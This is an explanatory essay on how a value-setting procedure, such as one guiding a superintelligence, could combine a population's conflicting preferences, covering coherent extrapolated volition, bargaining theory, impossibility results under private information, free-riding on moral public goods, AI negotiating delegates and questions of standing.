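# Combining a population's conflicting preferences without individual bargaining, in procedures that set long-run values

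## The problem of deciding for everyone at once

A value-setting procedure fixes, for a long time, the goals or rules by which people, or machines acting for them, steer the future. Drafting a constitution that nobody could later amend would be one example. Recent discussion mostly concerns a superintelligence, an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human, whose builders instruct it to shape the future on behalf of everyone. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* groups several such proposals under one description, an AI that does what a group wants, and traces their separate faults to that idea. Whatever the design, the procedure has to return a single answer even though people want different things from the future.

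Social choice theory studies this step. The philosopher Christian List's *Social Choice Theory* describes it as a group of models and results about turning individual inputs, such as votes, preferences or judgements, into collective outputs. The field's usual examples are elections and committees. AI developers already face a smaller version of the problem when they train a system on feedback from people who disagree, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research on ways to combine this feedback. A value-setting procedure may run only once, so its designers may not be able to correct a mistake the way a developer can by training the next model differently.

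### Two proposals

The best-known design is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as the goal for a superintelligence. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would fulfil his request without helping him. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to values. A person's extrapolated preference is what that person would want with more knowledge, more reflection and better self-understanding, and the AI would estimate it for every living human. It would also model how people change one another's minds, because people grow up among others. Then it would act where the resulting wishes "cohere rather than interfere".

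Coherence depends on how strong and settled people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so Yudkowsky allows a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity to cancel a weak, confused preference of 60%. He also asks for less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a wiki about AI alignment, gives the standard example: nearly everyone, after any amount of reflection, would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, but they might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips but not intervene in their choice of toppings.

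The paperclip case is easy because there is nothing to trade off. In Arbital's harder case, two people want juice and the helper can bring only one kind. The helper should look for a kind both like. If there is none, it should bring one that one person likes and the other can tolerate, and toss a coin to decide who gets their way. The coin toss is a rule for settling a conflict, so the proposal does need such a rule, at least where people's wishes conflict and doing nothing would be worse than an imperfect choice.

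Yudkowsky called his text obsolete within days of writing it, and Arbital advises against trying the scheme on a first advanced AI, even if the project's contributors could reject the result. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats the scheme as a historical precursor and does not assume that human flourishing has one coherent endpoint. The scheme is still worth knowing because few other proposals deal so directly with the problem of working out what everyone wants and acting on it.

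A more recent idea leaves the final goal open. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the word viatopia for a society that is heading towards a future close to the best possible, even if its members do not yet know what that future is. Lost walkers can similarly see the sense in climbing to higher ground before they know where they should end up. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which aims at a particular ideal society, and with the piecemeal approach of fixing the most urgent problem and then the next. Utopias have tended to look terrible to later generations, and he argues that the piecemeal approach does not help people set priorities when many enormous problems arrive together, such as whether to speed AI up for medicine or slow it down for safety.

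His provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance, very low risk of catastrophe, a wide range of futures still open, people able and willing to reflect on their values, and collective deliberation in which better arguments win over time. It also includes decision-making processes that help people realise what they value as fully as possible. A society that postpones choosing a final goal still has to choose these processes, and people will disagree about them too.

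### Bargaining, aggregation and a worked example

One of the two broad ways to get from many preferences to one outcome is individual bargaining, in which people make offers and counter-offers until they reach something that each affected person accepts. The mathematician John Nash gave the theory its modern form in his 1950 paper *The Bargaining Problem*. He considered two people who could cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. In his simplest case, neither could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. A bargain depends on consent, so anyone who dislikes the terms can refuse them.

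An aggregation rule needs no such consent. It is a fixed function that takes many people's preferences and returns one collective choice or ranking. Examples include majority voting and adding up everyone's scores to pick the highest total. People may have consented to the rule beforehand, but nobody has to agree to the particular result, and some will usually dislike it. The line between bargaining and aggregation can blur when a computer applies a formula that imitates the outcome of a bargain, but the formula is still an aggregation rule because nobody has bargained.

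In a hypothetical example, a hundred people must decide how to use distant galaxies that none of them will ever visit. Option A fills the galaxies with new, happy minds, option B uses them for human culture, and option C leaves them wild. The people fall into three groups, and everyone within a group feels the same way about the options.

| Use of the galaxies | Group 1 (45 people) | Group 2 (35 people) | Group 3 (20 people) |
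|---|---|---|---|
| A: new happy minds | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B: human culture | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| C: left wild | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

A preference is a comparison between outcomes. For example, members of group 1 prefer A to B and B to C. The numbers are utilities, which represent how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. Members of group 2 give C a utility of 0.6, which can be read as meaning that they would be equally content with C for certain or with a lottery with a 60% chance of B, their favourite, and a 40% chance of A, their least favourite.

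Using the same 0-to-1 scale for everyone is only a convention. The table would show 0 whether a member of group 3 found B mildly disappointing or unbearable. The table alone therefore can't justify an interpersonal comparison, such as judging that one person's loss is larger than another person's gain.

Economists often try to avoid such comparisons by looking for Pareto improvements, which are changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off, as each person judges it. Such changes are hard to object to. None exists here, because each of the three options is some group's favourite, so moving away from any option leaves the group that favours it worse off.

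The last term is the baseline, the outcome if the parties reach no agreement. Bargaining theorists also call it the disagreement point or threat point, and the economists Esteban and Sakovics describe it as the result of some presumably wasteful interaction after talks break down. Suppose the galaxies stay wild unless all hundred people agree. Then C is the baseline, group 3 already has what it wants, and group 1 has nothing to lose from a deal. Now suppose everyone's preferences are the same, but the largest group would take the galaxies if negotiation failed. The baseline becomes A, and group 1 can walk away without losing anything.

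### Why a lasting decision is different

Democracies often make decisions against the wishes of large minorities. The losers accept this partly because they can organise, persuade people, and win a later election. A value-setting procedure may remove that chance by leading to lock-in, a state in which nobody can in practice reverse a decision about values. If the hundred people choose B, group 3 gets its worst outcome for as long as the galaxies last. The minority can also lose much more than the majority gains. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, points out that under majority rule a majority could ban things it merely has no use for but which a minority values very highly.

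Most of the people who would live with the result are also not yet born when the decision is made. Yudkowsky compared the roughly six billion people then alive with a future of trillions, quadrillions or even octillions of lives. Those later people cannot vote, bargain or threaten to withdraw their support. They count only if the procedure gives them standing, meaning that it considers their preferences, or if the living happen to care about them.

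People alive today may also be wrong about values. Arbital imagines the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence with their own ideals and condemning all later generations to glorious death in battle. There is no particular reason to think the present century is the first to get its values right. MacAskill told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in February 2026 that locking in today's best guesses forever risks building in errors nobody can yet see. The rules of the procedure could also be wrong. Yudkowsky objected to permanently fixing how individuals' wishes interact because the programmers would have to get the terms exactly right on the first attempt.

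Having no procedure at all is not necessarily the safest course. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that one way to lose a good future is for humanity never to choose one, so that something like evolutionary competition determines the outcome instead. That outcome could be just as permanent as one set by a procedure, and it would be reached without consulting anyone.

### Would more reflection bring people together?

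Combining people's preferences would be easier if they came to want the same things once they knew enough and had thought for long enough. A procedure could then use the preferences they converged on, either by waiting for that to happen or by simulating the process. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against relying on such convergence.

People today agree on a good deal. Health, wealth and freedom are popular almost everywhere, but they are useful for nearly any purpose, so people who agree on them may still have different purposes. For example, a theory of well-being that counts only pleasure and one that counts only the satisfaction of preferences both now recommend curing diseases. With vastly more technological power, a life designed for pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which would have little value under the second theory. Some present agreement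 also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the United States government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Finally, few people have reflected much on their values, so their views may be close only because they haven't developed far, just as two walkers who leave the same spot on slightly different headings are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

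Superintelligent advisers could narrow the gap by correcting mistakes. Two people who disagree about legal euthanasia only because they expect different consequences might agree once they knew the facts, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that many moral disputes are partly of this kind. But advisers would start from each client's own values and use methods of reflection that the client approved. Many clients would want help carrying out their existing outlook, much as politicians choose advisers who share theirs. Others would hear the advisers' conclusion and decline to act on it. For example, a person may buy a partner a birthday present even while suspecting that centuries of ethical thought would lead to the conclusion that the money should be spent on strangers.

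The central argument is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If moral realism is true, there are moral facts independent of what anybody thinks, and people might discover them. But these facts could well be strange and demanding, and people might then believe them without acting on them, or avoid learning them. If there are no such facts, nothing outside people's own starting points leads them to the same views, and ethics has many "free parameters", questions that consistency and good information leave open. Even two people who end up as classical utilitarians, committed to producing the greatest total happiness, would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. The method of reflection has free parameters too, such as how much weight to give a strong intuition when it conflicts with a simple theory.

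This argument rests partly on Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim, which they defend elsewhere, that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the possible value, so small differences in values mean large losses. Someone who thinks many different futures would be nearly as good as the best can accept looser agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not rule out convergence. They think it more likely that there would be either almost no convergence or a broad convergence that includes many aliens and AIs than that humans would converge only with one another. For a value-setting procedure, a modest version of their conclusion is enough: reflection may remove many disagreements, but we cannot assume it will remove the most important ones.

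Recent changes in values offer some indirect evidence. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed surveys of 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. Country averages grew further apart on 27 of 40 questions about values. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the spread grew by 141%. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% when first surveyed to 18% in the latest survey, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%. However, countries in the same region grew more alike, and the widening on the seven most divisive questions levelled off in the later surveys. These findings count against the view that wealth, schooling and contact between cultures are already bringing values closer together, though they don't show what people would think under ideal conditions.

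In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call the hope of agreement the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace and still have a consistent geometry. They drop the axiom and treat lasting disagreement as the normal condition of human societies, which hold together through courts, conventions and habits of compromise. They also argue that Yudkowsky's proposal assumes the axiom. This reading fits the spirit of the proposal, since it gives people's idealised wishes authority over their present ones, but Yudkowsky did not count on unanimity. He thought a single unifying moral theory quite unlikely, and he took seriously a future in which 80% of humanity extrapolates to one set of values and 20% to another, and the 80% vote to disenfranchise the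 rest.

Abundance would not end the conflict, because people's wants about the world at large may have no limit. A very rich society could meet most people's wants for food, housing and comfort, but someone who values new happy minds or untouched nature could always use another galaxy. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore place more hope in trade among people who continue to disagree. If most people care chiefly about the Milky Way and a minority cares about the total amount of happiness, the majority can have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and each side gets nearly everything it wanted. They expect superintelligent delegates to make such deals easy to find and enforce. They also warn that the terms would depend on each party's power and on what would happen if the talks failed.

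## Why billions of people cannot bargain one by one

If trade can give people who disagree most of what they want, one way to settle the long-term future would be to let everyone trade until nobody objects. The best-known argument that this could work is the Coase theorem, based on Ronald Coase's work. If bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows who holds which rights, the people affected by a decision will reach an efficient outcome, one where no Pareto improvement remains. Suppose a factory's smoke does its neighbours $100 of harm and a filter costs $60. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the factory will buy the filter. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbours will pay it between $60 and $100 to install one. The filter goes in either way, and the rights only determine who pays.

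Coase treated bargaining without transaction costs as a benchmark and knew that these costs are high in practice. Among billions of people, they are only one of several obstacles, and reducing one obstacle may not reduce the others.

### The cost of deciding

Most of the difficulty of bargaining among billions of people comes from how people behave when a deal can't go ahead without them. The number of conversations is a poor measure of that difficulty. The world's 8.2 billion people form about 3.4 × 10^19 pairs, and if everyone spent one minute with everyone else, nonstop, the talks would take about 15,600 years. But a mediator could replace those talks by sending the same draft to everyone and collecting 8.2 billion replies, which computers could manage.

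The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock studied this behaviour in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* starts with two people who trade coconuts for apples. Many terms would leave both better off, so each tries to get a larger share of the gain by hiding how much they want the trade. This effort adds nothing to what they have in total. Still, neither can be too stubborn, because each loses their own gain if the talks fail. In a larger group, each person's consent is still worth the group's entire gain, because nobody gets anything without it, but each is less responsible for a failure that many others could also cause. People are also less certain about one another and slower to make concessions. Buchanan and Tullock expected the time and effort each participant spends to rise with the size of the group, probably at an increasing rate.

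Bargaining is easier when the group doesn't need any particular member's consent. Some municipalities allow an exception to their zoning rules unless 20% of the nearby property owners protest. If every owner had to agree, the most stubborn could try to extract the whole value of the project. Under the 20% rule, that owner will usually accept some compensation because he might not find enough allies to block the project.

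The chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* discusses a different drawback, which applies to weaker rules. Whenever a group can act without everyone's consent, each member risks being in the minority and suffering from a decision they opposed. The expected loss from such decisions falls as the required share of consent rises, reaching zero only at unanimity, while the time and effort needed to decide increase. Buchanan and Tullock add the expected loss to the burden of deciding and choose the rule with the lowest total. The following invented numbers, for one member of a group of 100, illustrate the method.

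| People who must agree | Expected loss from being overruled | Cost of deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 51 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 67 | 22 | 16 | 38 |
| 80 | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| 90 | 4 | 40 | 44 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Here the best rule requires 80 people to agree. Dictatorship takes the least time and effort, and unanimity best protects people from decisions that harm them, but both have a high combined total of effort and harm. If deciding took no time or effort, unanimity would be the best rule. Buchanan and Tullock regard that time and effort as the only reason for a rational person to accept anything less than unanimity.

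Lock-in makes it worse to be overruled. Tripling the middle column to reflect this brings the total to 54 at 80 people and 52 at 90, so the best rule now requires more people to agree. Unanimity is still much worse, with its total unchanged at 200.

Lock-in also weakens the argument for the method. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a person choosing a rule for a long series of decisions, without knowing when they will be on the winning side. That person can weigh their own likely gains against their own likely losses, without comparing them with anyone else's. Everyone might therefore agree to a rule that doesn't require unanimity. In a one-off decision about values, people may already know whether they will win. In the galaxies example, the 20 people who want the galaxies left wild can see that the other 80 prefer something else. They have no later decisions in which to make up the loss, so they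 have little reason to agree to majority rule.

Buchanan and Tullock were also cautious about communities whose members differ sharply. Such communities face high costs of both kinds, because agreement is hard to reach and members have good reason to fear one another's decisions. *The Calculus of Consent* advises deciding fewer things collectively and using the smallest unit that covers the people affected. This advice is hard to apply to a decision about the whole long-term future, unless the procedure can divide the future into parts.

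### Objections that no payment can remove

The stubborn property owner wants a better price, but other people refuse for reasons unrelated to money, such as a religious conviction that humans must not fill the heavens with artificial minds. Even if such people are very rare, they make unanimity hopeless.

If each of the world's 8.2 billion people independently has a one-in-a-million chance of holding an objection that no compensation could overcome, we should expect about 8,200 people to refuse. The probability that everyone accepts is (1 − 0.000001) raised to the power of 8.2 billion, which is about e^-8200, or roughly one in 10^3561. For unanimity to have even a 50% chance, each person's chance of refusing would have to be no more than about one in 12 billion.

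The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but real convictions cluster in families, churches and movements. If people came in blocs of a thousand who always thought alike, and each bloc had a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, the probability of unanimity would rise to about 0.03%. With blocs of a million, it would be about 99%. But no community of a million people is that uniform, and probably more than one person in a million has a conviction they would not sell.

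Relaxing the rule slightly has a much larger effect. A procedure that required only 99.999% of people to consent would allow 82,000 refusals, ten times the expected number, and would almost certainly succeed under the original assumptions. Whether the remaining few should have a veto is a moral question.

### Private information

Economists have shown that large groups can't be counted on to reach an efficient agreement when people know things about themselves that others don't. Buchanan and Tullock had earlier believed that rational people would eventually reach one, however many of them there were. They considered unanimity wasteful but workable.

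The central result is from Mailath and Postlewaite's *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990). A group faces a yes-or-no decision, and a yes requires everyone's agreement. Each person attaches a positive or negative value to a yes that only they know. These values are statistically independent, so knowing one person's value doesn't help predict another's. People can compensate one another, but the payments must come from within the group, and nobody has to accept a deal they expect to leave them worse off than the status quo. Under these and some mild further conditions, the probability of an efficient yes goes to zero as the number of people grows. The theorem holds for every procedure, including any sequence of offers and counter-offers and any formula a computer could apply. Mailath and Postlewaite also give a case in which everybody knows from the start that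 a yes would be efficient, and the probability of a yes still goes to zero.

Billions of people cannot bargain one by one because people can gain by misreporting their values. A sensible procedure would ask everyone how much they stand to gain or lose from a change, go ahead if the gains exceed the losses, and use payments from the gainers to compensate the losers. Gainers then have a reason to understate their gains, and losers have a reason to exaggerate their losses. Only the risk that a false report will block a change they want restrains them. That risk is considerable in a group of five, but in a group of a billion one report almost never changes the outcome, so people can still gain by misreporting and face almost no risk.

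Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, describe a row of people who each have a fair coin. A person gains one unit from a proposed change if their own coin or the next person's shows heads, and loses one unit if both show tails. On average, three quarters of the people gain and one quarter lose, so a group of 1,000 would have about 750 gainers, 250 losers and a net benefit of 500 units. If everyone could see who gained and who lost, each gainer could pay a third of a unit. This would raise the 250 units needed to compensate the losers in full and leave each gainer two thirds of a unit ahead.

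Now suppose that only the person concerned knows whether they gain or lose. A gainer who claims to be a loser avoids the payment and collects a unit of compensation, ending up two units ahead instead of two thirds of a unit. To prevent this, the procedure has to make what people pay or receive depend less on whether they report a gain or a loss. In a very large group, the report can make almost no difference, so everybody must receive practically the same payment. But a genuine loser will refuse anything less than one unit. The procedure would therefore have to pay one unit to each of the 1,000 people, with nobody left to collect the money from. Without that money it can't get everyone's consent, so the change doesn't happen.

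Lehrer and Neeman also calculate how fast the chance of agreement falls as the group grows. One report can change the decision only if the number of losers is exactly at a threshold, and in a large group no exact number is very likely. In their example, the likeliest number has a probability of about 7% among 100 people and about 0.0008% among 8.2 billion. The chance of agreement can't exceed the likeliest number's probability multiplied by a constant that depends partly on the largest payment the procedure may require. This limit is loose for small groups, but it falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of people.

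Lehrer and Neeman extended the earlier theorem to cases where neighbours' interests are correlated, as they are in real communities and among neighbours in the row who share a coin. Their result requires that one person's preferences reveal almost nothing about the population as a whole. But they consider only anonymous procedures, which respond to how many people report each preference and ignore who they are, and they assume that all sufficiently large groups use similar rules. They prove that, as the group grows, the amount of change and the payments both approach constants that do not depend on what anyone reports. If each person can veto a loss, the amount of change must approach zero, so a large group either stays close to the status quo or coerces some of its members.

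In American oil fields, several owners often drill into the same underground pool, and they generally agree that running the field as one unit would be more efficient. Yet Lehrer and Neeman cite a finding that in 1975, 116 years after prospectors first found petroleum in the United States, as many as 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not fully run this way. These figures fit the theory, but they don't separate the effect of private information from that of ordinary haggling.

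The theorem would fail under another kind of correlation. Suppose everyone knows that either all members of the group gain or all of them lose, but outsiders don't know which. A planner can threaten to fine everyone if their reports conflict, which makes honest reporting each member's best choice. Earlier economists had shown that even slight correlations allow a planner to design bets that reveal people's preferences at almost no cost. These bets work only if the planner can infer a person's preferences from that person's beliefs about others. Neeman examined this assumption in a later paper, completed in 2003, and used voluntary contributions to a public good to show what happens without it. Two people can hold the same beliefs about what the public wants and still want different things themselves, and then the planner can't use the bets to tell them apart. Lehrer and Neeman argue that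 this is normal in a free society, where everyone has access to much the same public information.

More recent work has found similar limits. *Strength in Numbers* (2021) starts from the known result that an efficient rule for providing a public good can't at once make honesty everyone's best policy, leave no participant worse off and balance its budget on average. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) proves that, under a procedure designed to be robust, the chance of providing the good falls toward zero as the number of participants grows, even where providing it for certain would be efficient. All these results assume that people's preferences are hidden, so they would not apply to a procedure that could accurately predict what people want without relying on their reports.

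### Paying for what everyone values

Even if there are no secrets and nobody loses from a proposal, bargaining can still fail because each person would like the others to contribute. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, applies this old problem to the long-term future. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries or an end to factory farming. Once it exists, everyone who wanted it benefits, including those who contributed nothing. For distant galaxies that nobody will visit, most of the benefits people care about could be moral public goods.

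The essay's example has three kinds of spending. "Basics" are things like food and shelter, which matter less and less as a person gets more of them. "Self-sims" are simulations of oneself, and they stand for anything that only one person values. "Consensium" stands for anything that everybody values, perhaps new civilisations full of flourishing people. If x is a person's spending on basics, y their spending on self-sims and g everyone's total spending on consensium, that person's utility is

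√x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g.

So a dollar spent on self-sims is worth five billion times as much to their owner as a dollar spent on consensium. The world has $100 trillion to spend.

| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

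Acting alone, a person with $10,000 buys $400 of basics and spends the rest on self-sims, for a utility of 260. If everyone agrees to match everyone else's contributions, each dollar a person contributes brings $10 billion of consensium, which that person values twice as much as a dollar of self-sims. Everyone then spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on consensium, and each person's utility rises to 505. But a person who spent their own money on basics and self-sims while everyone else contributed would reach about 755. Everyone has this same incentive, and if everyone acts on it, each person's utility falls back to 260.

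The obvious remedy is an assurance contract, in which people promise to pay only if enough others do. If the contract requires everyone who cares about the good to sign, nobody can gain by staying out, but a single irrational or misjudged person can make it fail. If it requires only 90%, people can stay out and hope that enough others will sign. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor modelled a contract of the second type for 1,000 people who value a dollar of consensium at 1% of a dollar spent on themselves. If 900 sign, each pays $1 and gets $9 of value. A person's signature determines whether the contract succeeds only when exactly 899 others sign. If more do, that person would have been better off not signing. In the equilibrium where everyone is equally likely to sign, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds about 33% of the time.

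A larger population doesn't always make this worse, because it also increases how much each dollar can bring in. With 100 million people who value consensium at 0.1% of self-sims, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it at 0.001%, the contract succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, even though success would give each signatory $900 of value for $1. So voluntary funding can work in a large population when the gains are enormous, but very large gains may not be enough.

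Other voluntary schemes have similar problems. Offering signatories a small payment if the contract fails barely changes the calculation. Schemes that match people's donations need money from outside the group. Saijo and Yamato proved in 2010 that, for some classes of one-round schemes, no voluntary design can guarantee that everyone contributes. Schemes with several rounds, where people can see who has already paid, may do better, but Forethought says it spent less time looking for these.

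Technology might introduce a new way to avoid paying. Someone who expects a request for money could alter their own mind so that they no longer care about the good being funded. The organiser would then leave them out of the deal, and others would fund what they originally wanted. Organisers could commit in advance to include everyone who had ever cared, but people might try to change themselves before the organisers did so. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor conclude that taxation is the best approach they know of. A government can make people contribute, although it may also make them pay for things they don't value.

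The example assumes that a second galaxy is worth as much to someone as the first. People today often give a fairly fixed share of their money to good causes, however much good each dollar does, and if that continued, coordination would not increase the total. Some people might also cooperate without enforcement. On one contested theory of rational choice, a person should treat their decision as evidence of what many similar people, perhaps in distant parts of the universe, will decide. Someone who accepts this theory has no reason to free-ride, because free-riding would be evidence that the others do it too. But a procedure for everyone can't assume that everyone accepts the theory.

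### People and animals who cannot attend

Bargaining gives weight only to those who can refuse a deal, so the bargainers need not offer anything to future people or animals. Agreement is even easier without them, because the bargainers can shift burdens onto them. A deal that all 8.2 billion living people accepted might be a Pareto improvement among the living and still be disastrous for everyone who came later.

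If absent parties gain only through the sympathy of some of those present, their share depends on the number and wealth of these sympathisers, not on how much the absent have at stake. A trustee could bargain for them instead, but somebody would have to appoint the trustee and decide how many seats the absent should have. Those present can't settle this by bargaining without leaving out the absent.

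It is also hard to instruct the trustee, because who exists later depends on the decision. In the galaxies example, option A creates vast numbers of new minds that would presumably be glad to have been created, while option C creates none of them. The trustee would have to know whether to speak for these minds before the hundred people had decided whether to create them.

### What AI delegates could change

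The main reply to these objections is that bargaining is expensive because humans do it. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier (2025) argues for AI delegates that would know their users' preferences in detail and negotiate with millions of other delegates at once. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In one example, the delegate of a parent whose child has asthma quotes a price for driving a diesel truck down their street. The truck's delegate either pays the residents or chooses another route, and if a neighbour has to reach the hospital, everyone's delegates drop the price. In another, 10,000 residents learn that a factory wants to increase its emissions. Their delegates almost instantly agree on a joint price, whereas today the residents might never organise.

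The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about markets in *The Coasean Singularity*. They expect AI agents to greatly reduce the costs of searching, communicating and writing contracts. Human negotiators run out of time, but an AI agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it can start early, hold many negotiations at once and continue each one for longer.

If this is right, it changes the earlier table of costs. Dividing the cost of deciding by ten raises the number of people who must agree under the best rule from 80 to 90. Dividing it by a hundred reduces the cost of unanimity from 200 to 2, and unanimity becomes the best rule. This is the strongest case for delegates, but it assumes that computing power reduces the cost of getting the last few consents as much as the cost of getting the first. Part of the cost of those last consents comes from stubbornness,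 and a delegate that never tires can hold out for as long as its user likes.

Evidence about agents that act for people comes mostly from shopping and hiring. Shahidi and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which agents shopped, searched for products and negotiated, though imperfectly. They also cite Jabarian and Henkel, who found that job seekers could do better when an AI interviewed them than when a human did, and Wiles and colleagues, who found that algorithmic help with application essays significantly raised hiring rates. But when applying is easy, employers may receive so many applications that they struggle to find the right candidate.

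In all these settings, both sides can usually deal with somebody else instead. Buchanan and Tullock pointed out that competition leaves little room for strategic bargaining in a market, because a seller who asks too much loses the buyer. But members of a single political group have to agree with one another, so good results from bargaining in shopping or hiring are weak evidence that it would work for a deal that needs everyone's consent.

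Krier does consider holdouts. Suppose a developer wants to put up an ugly building and needs every homeowner's agreement. The homeowners could form a bargaining club in which each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Since everyone would receive the same payment, Krier argues, inflating one's figure would only risk losing the deal. That is true for most members. But if the payment has to satisfy everybody, the highest figure determines it, and the person who entered that figure can gain by raising it. If the payment can be lower than the highest figure, the club overrules whoever asked for more than the payment.

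Krier also suggests taxing people on the prices they claim, reducing the voting weight of those who repeatedly make extreme demands, and requiring a coalition that blocks a project to reimburse those who lose by it. These measures would discourage bluffing, but they would have to be compulsory, because nobody who planned to hold out would volunteer for them. Because they work by penalizing refusal, they would penalize a sincere objector as much as a bluffer. A tax on the stated price also makes no sense for someone who would not give up a conviction at any price.

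Delegates that make communication easier also leave the problem of private information unsolved. Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem already assumes that communication takes no time or effort, so making it easier only brings real bargaining closer to the theorem's conditions. A loyal delegate has the same reason to exaggerate its user's losses as the user does, and may be better at it. Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold information to get better prices. The problem would disappear if the procedure could read each user's true preferences from their delegate, but Krier wants users to have complete privacy and control over the profiles that their delegates build.

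The profile might still be wrong. A person selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to explain to an agent. A buyer cares about location, light, schools, safety and much else, and may not be able to put it all into words. Shahidi and colleagues warn that when preferences have so many dimensions, small errors in reporting them can spread. Choosing between long-term futures is much more like buying a house than selling one. The procedure would also need to verify that each delegate represents a different living person, since one user could otherwise pose as thousands of people by creating thousands of delegates.

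Free-riding also remains a problem. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor assume that superintelligence will remove many of the ordinary obstacles to making deals and keeping promises, but they still find no reliable voluntary way to fund moral public goods. Future people and animals gain little directly, since they can't instruct a delegate. AI might help a trustee work out their interests, but others would still have to choose the trustee.

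Bargaining also requires starting rights. Before delegates can negotiate over noise, somebody must decide whether people have a right to make it or a right to quiet. Krier accepts that this choice affects who ends up richer, and therefore which deals people make. A poor farmer who needs cash may sell a factory the right to pollute, even if the pollution does great harm. Krier leaves these starting rights to existing law and democratic politics. He also wants the state to enforce contracts and to forbid some actions outright, such as building weapons that could threaten civilisation. For fundamental community decisions, he proposes that delegates switch from prices to a system that gives everyone's vote equal weight. A procedure that sets long-run values mostly involves decisions of that kind, so even Krier's scheme would settle them partly by an aggregation rule.

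Delegates remove much of the work of finding, contacting and talking to people, and make it easier for scattered groups to organise. But some people will still sincerely refuse, and people will still have reasons to misreport their preferences or free-ride. Delegates also can't give absent parties the power to refuse. Most of these difficulties ease if the procedure no longer needs everyone's consent.

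Ledyard and Palfrey (1990), in *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms*, showed that compulsory participation makes one version of the problem easier. Each member of a group has one unit of wealth, and a project costs a fixed number of units. Each member places either a high or a low value on the project, and only that member knows which. If people can refuse to take part, a large group will never carry out the project, unless everyone knows in advance that sharing the cost by lottery would leave nobody worse off on average. If participation is compulsory, the group can hold a vote and, if enough people vote yes, draw lots to decide who pays. No other procedure does better for a range of ways to weigh the interests of the two types of members.

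Nobody has a reason to lie in such a vote, because a person's answer affects only whether the project goes ahead, not their chance of paying if it does. But this also means some people will lose their whole unit of wealth to a project they voted against.

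## Whose preferences count, and how they are learned

A procedure that doesn't require everyone's consent still requires information about what people want. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the design of such a procedure into three decisions: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are), and aggregation (how to combine them). Designers have to make all three before the procedure starts. They can't leave them to the AI, because an AI that polled people about who should have standing would already need a list of people to poll, a way of polling them, and a rule for counting the answers. Democracies have the same problem. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

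Baum aims this argument at designers who hope to avoid imposing their own ethics by building an AI that follows society's. Society has many possible aggregate views rather than one, depending on the three decisions, and some of them could be disastrous.

Arbital suggests that people who disagree about values might still agree on a procedure for resolving the disagreement, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on the experimental method that should settle it. Arbital adds that such agreement is easier while nobody knows what the procedure will conclude. When the question is whose preferences count, people can often guess the conclusion, which makes agreement harder.

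### Who has standing

In the galaxies example, 55 of the hundred people would rather leave the galaxies wild (option C) than fill them with new minds (option A). Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15, and elections exclude this age group. Suppose 25 of the hundred are children and 18 of them prefer C. Without the children, A beats C by 38 to 37.

Arbital would give standing to every living human, including small children, tribes that have never heard of AI, and any frozen patients whom doctors could one day revive. It would include these groups because ignoring living people for being powerless seems unkind, because they will be present in the future that the AI shapes, and because their relatives might object to leaving them out.

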